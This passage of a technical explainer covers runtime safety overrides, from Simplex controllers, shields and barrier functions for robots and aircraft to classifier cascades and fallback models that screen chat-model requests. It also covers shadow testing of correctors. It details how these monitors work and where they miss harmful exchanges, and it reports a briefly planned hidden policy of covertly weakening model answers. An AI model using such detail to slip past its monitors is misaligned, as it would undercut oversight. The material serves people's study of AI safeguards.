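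The safety proof is short. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another plan it has checked, so a safe plan is always available. This holds no matter how bad the two controllers are, as long as the decision module is correct. A poor fallback controller makes the system more cautious, because the module rejects good commands that come without a safe plan.

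Mehmood and colleagues first simulated 12 robots that had to cross a circle to the opposite side. They deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. The decision module rejected their plan 10 times, and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

In the second experiment, simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The advanced controller flew each aircraft straight across the circle. The fallback controller used neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues adapted it from two aircraft to several. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

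| Aircraft | Closest distance with the neural networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Both systems kept four aircraft safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened less because it only had to preserve the required distance.

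Computing time may be a limit with 15 aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run less than four times faster than real time, so the two seconds between decisions would be enough to simulate only about seven seconds of a crossing that takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or parallel processors would help. Without them, the system would remain safe because the stored plan stays in force when a check finishes late, but the advanced controller might seldom regain control.

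### Shields

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command with another controller's, whereas a shield blocks only commands that would break a formal rule. Alshiekh et al. developed shielding for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2018).

Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A program then works out which actions in each state leave it possible to satisfy the rule. For example, a warehouse robot might use one unit of battery per metre and be required never to run out of battery away from its charger. It is 4 metres from the charger with 6 units left. If it moves a metre further away, it will have exactly the 5 units it needs to return, so the shield allows the move. A second such move would leave it 6 metres away with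 4 units, so the shield blocks that move but still lets the robot wait or turn back.

The original method needs a finite number of states and actions. Phan and colleagues point out that a machine with continuously varying speeds therefore needs a simplified model that groups the speeds into a finite number of cases, and that the guarantee then depends on that simplification.

A controller trained with such a filter may also depend on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, replacing each unrecoverable action with a recoverable one and using the replacement as the training example. When tested without the filter, these controllers took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Controllers penalized for each unrecoverable action during training took none. The first group's training had not included the consequences of unrecoverable actions, so these controllers had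 not learned to avoid them. An operator who plans to remove or change a filter later should first test the controller without it in simulation.

### Control barrier functions

Where a machine accepts any value of acceleration or steering within a range, a filter can adjust the command by exactly as much as safety requires. It needs a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the chosen safe set of states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At each moment, the filter takes the advanced controller's command u_des and finds the nearest acceptable command u:

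minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

and to the machine's physical limits on u. Here f(x) describes how the state changes by itself and g(x) how the command affects it, so the first term of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The machine may therefore approach the boundary, but it must do so more and more slowly, and it can't cross.

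For the braking car, let h be the distance that would remain after a full stop:

h = d − v²/10

Its rate of change is −v(1 + u/5), where u is the acceleration. If α(h) is simply k·h, the constraint becomes

u ≤ 5(k·h/v − 1)

The table shows what happens at 20 m/s when the advanced controller asks for an acceleration of 3 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Distance to obstacle | Simplex | Barrier function, k = 1 | Barrier function, k = 0.5 |
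|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 80 m | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 m | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 50 m | 3 | −2.5 | −3.75 |
| 43 m | −5 | −4.25 | −4.6 |

These filters, which engineers often call "minimally invasive", make the smallest change that satisfies the constraint, but they start changing commands earlier than Simplex does. The filter is already limiting acceleration at 104 m when k is 0.5, and at 72 m when k is 1. A passenger will probably prefer the filter's gradual braking, while an operator who wants the advanced controller left alone as long as possible may prefer Simplex.

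The guarantee requires that an acceptable command always exists. Distance alone would not work as h for this car, because distance changes at a rate of −v, which acceleration doesn't affect at that instant. The choice of h must also account for how hard the car can actually brake. Mehmood and colleagues warn that the optimisation can have no solution at some step, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for that case. A filter that updates only every 0.1 s also needs extra margin, because the formula assumes continuous adjustment.

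### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used this kind of override since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) corrects a human pilot rather than an AI model, but Hobbs and colleagues class it as a Simplex design. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

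In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This save shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but not how often it fails to act or acts unnecessarily.

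The developers required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. For example, it must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, which is also relevant to who is responsible when an override is wrong.

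This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, which removes all of its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

To define a needless activation of Auto GCAS, its developers measured how long a pilot could still wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The results led to a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less time than that remains, an activation doesn't count as needless, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Auto GCAS therefore has 1.5 seconds in which to act, and every allowance for sensor error or delay reduces that time. Pilots who have to fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

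Other machines need a different balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door should almost never fail to detect a person in its way, even if it sometimes reopens for no reason.

### Deep-learning controllers on real hardware

Much of the research on neural controllers has used simulation, but Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems. They divided one computer chip into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network, and the other ran the decision module and the safe controller and handled the sensors needed for safety. An attacker who broke into the first part could not directly change the second.

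The first system balanced a pendulum. A formula gave each state an instability score, from 0 at perfect balance to 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller was certain to recover. The safe controller took over at 1 and returned control only below 0.1, which kept control from switching back and forth. The network had to answer within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of its 10,000 answers took 3.98 milliseconds. If an answer came late, the module could switch to the safe controller whatever the score.

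Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this implementation's guarantee. The module checked the pendulum's current state but not its next one, so a bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the module reacted. This never happened in their experiments, partly because they had estimated the region cautiously.

The second system was a rover that followed a corridor about two metres wide. As the rover neared a wall or obstacle, the safe controller limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within its 0.1 s cycle. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The safe controller limited these commands near the walls, and the rover finished the course without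 a safety stop.

The researchers set the speed zones by experiment because the floor was slippery. They tested the forward zones at the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, but kept the side zones small to avoid constant false stops in the narrow corridor. They justified the small side zones by noting that the network's normal limit was 1 m/s, but the attack exceeded that limit. One successful run at double that limit is therefore weak evidence that the sides were safe.

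### When the model of the world is wrong

All these guarantees concern a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, so if the model is wrong, the car can crash even when the switching logic works as proved. On a wet road, the car's brakes might slow it at 3.5 m/s² instead of 5, and it would need 57 m to stop from 20 m/s. A decision module that still used the dry-road figures would switch to the safe controller 43.2 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at nearly 10 m/s.

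Engineers can plan for the weakest braking they expect. If that is 3.5 m/s², the switch must happen with at least 60.9 m left, almost 18 m earlier than on a dry road. The same approach works for other disturbances, provided the module has time to check all possible outcomes. Mehmood and colleagues did this check in about 1.5 milliseconds for seven simulated robots with uncertain positions and speeds. Their test with 15 aircraft assumed an exact model.

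Errors in perception are harder to bound. Phan and colleagues assume that no obstacle extends more than 1 cm into the gap between the lines of sight of neighbouring sensors. Their test obstacles were at least half a metre wide, but a thin pole could violate that assumption. The safe part of Nesti and colleagues' system used only LiDAR, not camera images. LiDAR measures distances with laser light and doesn't need a neural network to interpret them. That works for avoiding walls, but a car can't detect a red traffic light from LiDAR distances alone.

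In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues set out a research agenda for machines that rely on foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to interpret images. They keep Simplex as the layer that operates while the machine is running. The foundation model should turn images into an explicit description of objects, positions and movements, which other components can check. Each entry in the description should include a measure of its uncertainty, and the model should be able to output "unknown". The researchers don't try to prove the whole model correct.

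Zheng and colleagues propose setting the decision module's thresholds partly through tests near the limits of safe operation. They say these thresholds are not formal guarantees, so a verified safe controller can still depend on a trigger with only statistical support. Their agenda combines existing methods, but they don't test the complete system.

It would help the car decide when to brake if the model reported the uncertainty in its distance estimates. With brakes that respond 0.3 s late, the car has to switch to the safe controller 53.2 m from the obstacle. If the model estimates that the obstacle is 60 m away, give or take 5 m, the car can continue until the next check. If the uncertainty is 10 m, the obstacle may be only 50 m away, so the car has to brake now. If the model doesn't report the obstacle, the decision module has no distance to check and leaves the advanced controller in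 charge.

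## Screening a chat model and switching to a fallback model

A self-driving car can hand control to a braking controller that engineers have proved safe. Nobody can prove that a chat model is safe, so a chat service needs a fallback that is safer for some other reason, usually because it is less capable. Anthropic runs such a system commercially for its Claude models. Classifiers screen every request, and if they flag one on certain subjects, a less capable Claude model answers it.

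This trigger is meant to detect danger rather than error. The newest model might correctly answer a request for malicious software, and Anthropic wants to withhold the answer for that reason. A false trigger is therefore one that fires on a harmless request.

### A probe and a second classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe screening that is meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

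1. While the primary model writes, a linear probe reads its activations at every layer and keeps a running score of how harmful the exchange looks.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the request and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high.

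The combined score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a score before it is converted to a probability, so 0 corresponds to 50%. Suppose the probe gives 2 (88%) and the second classifier gives −3 (5%). The combined score is −0.25, or 44%. A very low score from the second classifier can largely offset a high probe score, but the probe still keeps the result well above the second classifier's 5%.

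Combining the probe with the second classifier helps because they make different mistakes. The probe's scores matched the second classifier's less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers matched each other. On a set of about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain harmful answers, the combination let fewer through than either part alone.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and weight each position in proportion to e raised to the averaged score, so a position with an averaged score of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with −3. Training therefore barely penalises a low score on the innocent opening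 of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalises a high score in a harmless one.

Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The system scored conversations without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can flag this many exchanges because a false alarm at the first stage uses only extra computing time.

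Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% with the earlier system to 0.05% with the new one. That overstates the effect of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and compared with that rate the drop is about a third. A two-stage version without the probe refused even less than the new system, 0.036%. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so it is an upper limit on false triggers as a share of traffic.

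In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

### Why two stages cost less

Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage per exchange, c₂ the cost of the second, and q the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. As with SOFAI's fast and slow solvers, the average cost is

c₁ + q·c₂

The table sets c₂ to 1 and uses the shares that Cunningham and colleagues report.

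| Design | Cost of first stage | Share passed on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier reads everything | none | 100% | 1 |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe first | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

In the middle row, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total, so the first stage has more room for savings. A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the primary model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

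The setup in the last row needs about one-eighth as much computing as the one in the middle row, which matches the reported reduction. The 40-fold reduction reported against an older classifier that screened everything comes partly from a more efficient second-stage model. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

A cascade can't catch what its first stage misses. If the probe flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage confirms 95% of those, the system stops about 90% overall. Lowering the probe's threshold catches more but raises q and therefore the compute required. The probe also can't replace the second stage, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

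### Which requests another model answers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model reserved for vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that cover many more subjects than the earlier ones, so the 0.05% refusal rate doesn't apply to it. Most flagged requests go to a less capable model. Anthropic considers this far better for the user than a refusal.

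At launch, the fallback model was always Claude Opus 4.8. The rules have since become more specific, as Anthropic's help pages *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explain. The table shows which model takes over in the Claude apps.

| Subject of the request | Asked of Fable 5 or 5.1 | Asked of Opus 5 | Asked of Opus 5.5 |
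|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | no switch | Opus 5 |
| Development of the most advanced language models | an Opus model | no switch | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's own reasoning | an Opus model | blocked | blocked |

The models have different safeguards because their capabilities differ. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so it gave Opus 5 roughly the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5, so questions sent to it about virology, toxicology or molecular design may go to Opus 5 instead. Someone who asks Opus 5.5 to explain a lab result should still get an answer from it.

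The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. If the benefits office ran its assistant on Opus 5.5, an applicant who asked about sick pay and attached a hospital's toxicology report might set off the biology classifier.

The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If it does, the user can reword the message, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity or life sciences.

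### A block in the middle of an answer

The classifiers can fire after the primary model has written part of its answer. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers who have turned fallback on, if the developer's program receives the text as the model writes it, the partial answer stays on the screen, a marker shows where the first model stopped, and the fallback model continues from there. If the program waits for the complete answer, the service drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

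The same question can therefore produce a text written by one model or by two. When there are two, the fallback model continues from what the first model wrote, including its mistakes, but doesn't receive the first model's reasoning.

After a switch, the conversation normally stays with the fallback model. The flagged request stays in the conversation, so the primary model's classifiers would probably fire again on every turn, and the customer might pay for each failed attempt. For developers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback, the service keeps the choice for about an hour by storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered. In the apps, the model menu stays on the fallback until the user changes it. Switching back may set off the same classifier unless the user first edits the message.

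A false trigger can affect more than the flagged question. If a classifier wrongly flags the third question in a conversation of 20, the less capable fallback model may answer that question and the 17 after it. The share of flagged requests then understates the share of answers that come from the fallback.

App users see a notice when the model changes and a label on each response showing which model wrote it. They can also turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

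### What the API returns

Developers who use Claude through the API, the interface for other companies' software, get an automatic switch to a fallback model only if they request it. A flagged request returns a success status code, the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Software that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal, and the user may see an empty reply.

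A developer who turns fallback on can accept Anthropic's recommended model for each category or name up to three models to try in order. The response then contains three pieces of evidence about the switch:

- the name of the model that produced the returned message;
- a marker with the model that declined, the model that took over and the category;
- a list of every attempt, with the tokens each one used.

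The marker is missing on later turns that go straight to the fallback, because no model declined them. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) therefore advises developers to rely on the list of attempts. Statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback answers. The documented response includes no trigger score or threshold, so it is not a full decision record.

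If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal and the name of a model to try directly. When several agents work on one task, each agent's requests need their own fallback setting, and only the agent whose request is refused switches models.

### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally hidden from users. It covered requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic worried about speeding up competitors who might lack comparable safeguards. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, the safety document published with the model, which stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests and that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

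Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective. The system card listed three methods: changing the prompt, adding a steering vector to the model's activations, or using a small fine-tuned addition to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It gave a separate figure for the visible fallbacks, which was less than 5% of sessions.

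Researchers objected to the policy within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his newsletter Interconnects, that the visible filters were frustrating but consistent, and that the hidden safeguard was damaging.

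Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted by Willison (2026), gives the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated 11 June. Accounts that describe these requests as rerouted are accurate only for this later version.

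There was a trade-off, since Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But a hidden false trigger does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who doesn't know a safeguard was triggered may build on a deliberately weakened answer, whereas a visible switch lets them reword the question or use another company's model. Users also can't complain about a safeguard they don't notice, and without complaints, people outside Anthropic would have had difficulty checking its claim of very few false positives.

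### False triggers on legitimate work

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. Their trigger rate, less than 5% of sessions, is hard to compare with the weapons classifiers' 0.05%, which is a share of single queries. If every session had 20 independent requests, a 5% chance of at least one trigger per session would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is about five times the earlier rate, but Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects. Both rates include justified and false triggers.

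Fallback rates also vary widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic tells people who do routine security work on Fable 5 to expect high fallback rates, and doesn't recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist may in practice have to choose between using Opus 5 and applying to a verification programme.

A false trigger can cost the customer money too. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. It now charges for them in three categories: biology, language-model development and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and it chose the categories where it measures few false triggers. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free, which suggests that false triggers are more common there.

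### Benchmark scores from two models

Automatic fallback also makes test results harder to interpret, because a score published for Fable 5 may include answers from Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators dealt with this in June 2026.

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, as Fable 5's. About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 ranked first with the blended score.

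Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with fallback answers from Opus 4.8 and once counting every refusal as a failure. The scores on its overall index were close, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied the right answers to about 38% of the questions.

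Agents' Last Exam tests agents on long tasks. The evaluators had to search the logs to identify the tasks Fable 5 had handled alone, because the software didn't record switches in the answers. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these tasks, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It passed 17.6% of the tasks where a switch occurred and 22.0% overall. The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If every refusal had led to a switch, the overall rate would have been 21.0%, so the figures probably don't all describe the same set of tasks.

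The blended score is the best guide for someone who uses the Claude apps with automatic switching. Counting refusals as failures shows what a developer gets without fallback. Scoring only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone comes closest to measuring the model itself, but this excludes many of the biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a fair comparison has to test the other models on the same selection.

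The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all of the model's traffic for 30 days and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, now lets testers name fallback models and reports the category of a refusal if no model answers. Even if testers keep good records, a score can become outdated without any change to the model's weights, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

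### How OpenAI handles flagged requests

OpenAI used a similar switch in early 2026. Its notice *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. API logs showed which model had responded. At the time of the notice, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a message about the switch, but OpenAI promised to add messages elsewhere within days. Flagged users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

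OpenAI says that risky-looking requests to some GPT-5.6 models, released in mid-2026, instead get an additional safety check. The user sees a message that the check is under way and may take extra time. If the answer passes, it continues from the model the user chose. If not, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. A user who doesn't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and less capable, but OpenAI states that the check won't switch models without telling the user.

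OpenAI's checks can affect more of a user's requests than Anthropic's. If an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account, whatever the subject, so a security researcher may wait longer for help with an unrelated letter. Anthropic's documented switch applies to one conversation. OpenAI said in early 2026 that it planned to move most checks from accounts to single requests.

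When a harmless request sets off the trigger, OpenAI's extra check delays the answer but doesn't change the model. Anthropic's fallback avoids that check, but a weaker model may handle the rest of the conversation. The benefits office has a reason to avoid automatic switching even when the fallback writes good answers, because the office calibrated its correctors and thresholds on the first model's errors. It can leave fallback off in the API and send flagged questions to a caseworker.

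## Testing and maintaining the combined system

Even if the benefits office has tested its primary model, trigger and corrector separately, it may not know whether the three together decide better than the primary model alone. The trigger may select the cases that the corrector handles badly, or a file's format may change between components. The office therefore has to test the whole system, and it can start by running it on live applications without at first letting the corrector change their outcomes.

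### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the system computes and stores every correction, but the primary model's decision takes effect. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney in the new patients' images.

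The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age hardly helped. Most of the trouble came from the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so no test on the stored JPEGs could have revealed the problem. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs too, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

Live conditions also expose timing faults. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to embodied agents (AI systems that control a body, such as a robot's) first in isolation and then in shadow. The isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and the shadow runs found the other 40%. Problems with retrying failed actions appeared only in shadow.

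A stored correction is evidence only if someone establishes the right answer. In the benefits office, caseworkers should determine that answer without seeing the primary model's or the corrector's decision, since a proposed answer can sway them. Of the 75 studies in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, far fewer reported checking outputs against the true outcome on site than reported technical scores such as AUROC.

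The office should also decide beforehand which results would justify switching the corrector on. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) did this for a monitor that looks for errors a language model has turned into plausible text. The monitor had to have no recurring false alarms left unfixed, to have either caught a real error or raised no alarms, and to cost almost nothing to run on days without alarms. On its first day in shadow mode, it mistook repeated star ratings for filler text in about ten sources. After Wu fixed this, it raised no alarms for the next 26 days.

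The criteria therefore allowed a monitor to go live before it had caught anything. Wu accepted this because one setting would return the monitor to shadow mode. But Wu then found that the program never read that setting, so switching the monitor on would have had no effect.

A shadow run can't show how people will respond to a correction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports one in which a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process continued to allocate rental assistance. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. This result supports the model's predictions but doesn't show that assistance would have kept those people housed, so the researchers planned a randomised trial to find out.

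The benefits office's next step is a limited release, in which the corrector acts on a random 5% of applications. The office can then compare appeals and caseworkers' behaviour between those applications and the other 95%.

### The four-way table

Suppose caseworkers establish the right answer for 2,000 applications from the shadow run. Each application falls into one of four groups.

| | Right after correction | Wrong after correction |
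|---|---|---|
| Right before correction | 1,882 | 18 |
| Wrong before correction | 38 | 62 |

The error rate falls from 5% to 4%. To see whether that could be chance, the office can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 1,944 cases where correction made no difference to whether the decision was right. If the corrector were as likely to spoil a decision as to fix one, the other 56 cases would split about evenly. With b decisions fixed and c spoiled, the test statistic is

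χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (38 − 18)² / 56 ≈ 7.1

A corrector with no net effect would produce a value this large less than 1% of the time. If the office instead treated 5% and 4% as results from two separate samples of 2,000, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because it compares both decisions on the same applications.

The test also saves labour. Caseworkers only have to check the decisions that the corrector changed, because it can't have fixed or spoiled any others. If it changed 60 of the 2,000 decisions, checking those takes 10 hours, compared with 333 hours for the full set. The office still needs to check a random sample of the unchanged decisions to estimate how many errors the trigger missed.

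Cases in the same group of the table can involve different amounts of harm. If the corrector turns a payment that was slightly too low into a refusal, the case counts as wrong both before and after the correction, although the applicant is much worse off. The office should therefore also record the amount and direction of each change.

The overall gain can also conceal a group for whom the corrector does harm.

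| Type of applicant | Applications | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 1,500 | 30 | 4 |
| Two or more employers | 300 | 6 | 3 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 2 | 11 |

Among self-employed applicants, the corrector fixed two decisions and spoiled eleven. With only 13 cases, the office should use exact binomial probabilities. If the corrector were equally likely to fix or spoil a decision, a split at least this uneven would have a 2.2% chance of occurring. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who examines enough groups will find an uneven split. Still, the office would lose little by switching the corrector off for self-employed applicants while collecting more cases, since it fixed so few of their decisions.

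A model can also look safer than it is when a group is small. Kwong and colleagues broke down their final results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal area. Among the girls, the model found all six kidneys that needed surgery, but a model that misses up to 39% of such cases could plausibly get the same result.

### What silence proves

Suppose caseworkers check 3,000 applications from the shadow run and find no harmful corrections. If the true rate of harmful corrections is h and the cases are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − h)^3000. This probability falls to 5% when h is about 0.1%, so the office can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For n cases without harm, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

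At 10,000 applications a day, a rate of 0.1% still means ten harmful corrections daily. The limit also depends on what the office counts. If the corrector changed only 90 of the 3,000 decisions, the limit on the share of *changes* that do harm is 3/90, or about 3.3%. If the applicants work for 100 employers and any harm depends on the employer's payslip, the sample is closer to 100 independent trials than to 3,000, so the limit is near 3%.

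A trigger that never fires may be broken. In the production system that Wu studied, 67 automatic checks had run for months on empty text, and all had passed. Wu now tests each of the monitor's rules by disabling it and confirming that a known failure then gets through. The rules caught all six known failures in the test set but none of four new kinds of failure.

The monitor raised no alarms during 12 days of observation after it went live. Wu reports its precision, the share of alarms that are right, as undefined because there were no alarms to divide by. A benefits office can learn more from a period without alarms if it adds a few applications with known errors each week, blocks payment on them, and counts how many the trigger catches.

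### Shared blind spots

If the primary model is wrong in 2% of cases and the trigger misses 20% of those errors, 0.4% of all decisions are wrong and unflagged, or 40 a day in the benefits office. If the trigger misses 60% because it was trained on the same data as the primary model, the figure is 1.2%, or 120 a day. The trigger's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the primary model's errors it misses, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how far a checking model's errors overlap with those of the model it checks.

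*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would seem plausible to any model. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing another supplier's model as a checker therefore helps, but it may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks, especially if both are accurate.

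The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but letting a majority vote override the best single model would have lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 84.3%.

These agreement rates cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they are higher than the share of the primary model's errors that a disagreement trigger misses. For example, if the second model is also wrong in half of the cases the primary model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of that half, the trigger misses 30% of the primary model's errors.

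When models review longer texts, the overlap is smaller. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song notes that the same-model records lack the raw outputs. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

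### What goes wrong in service

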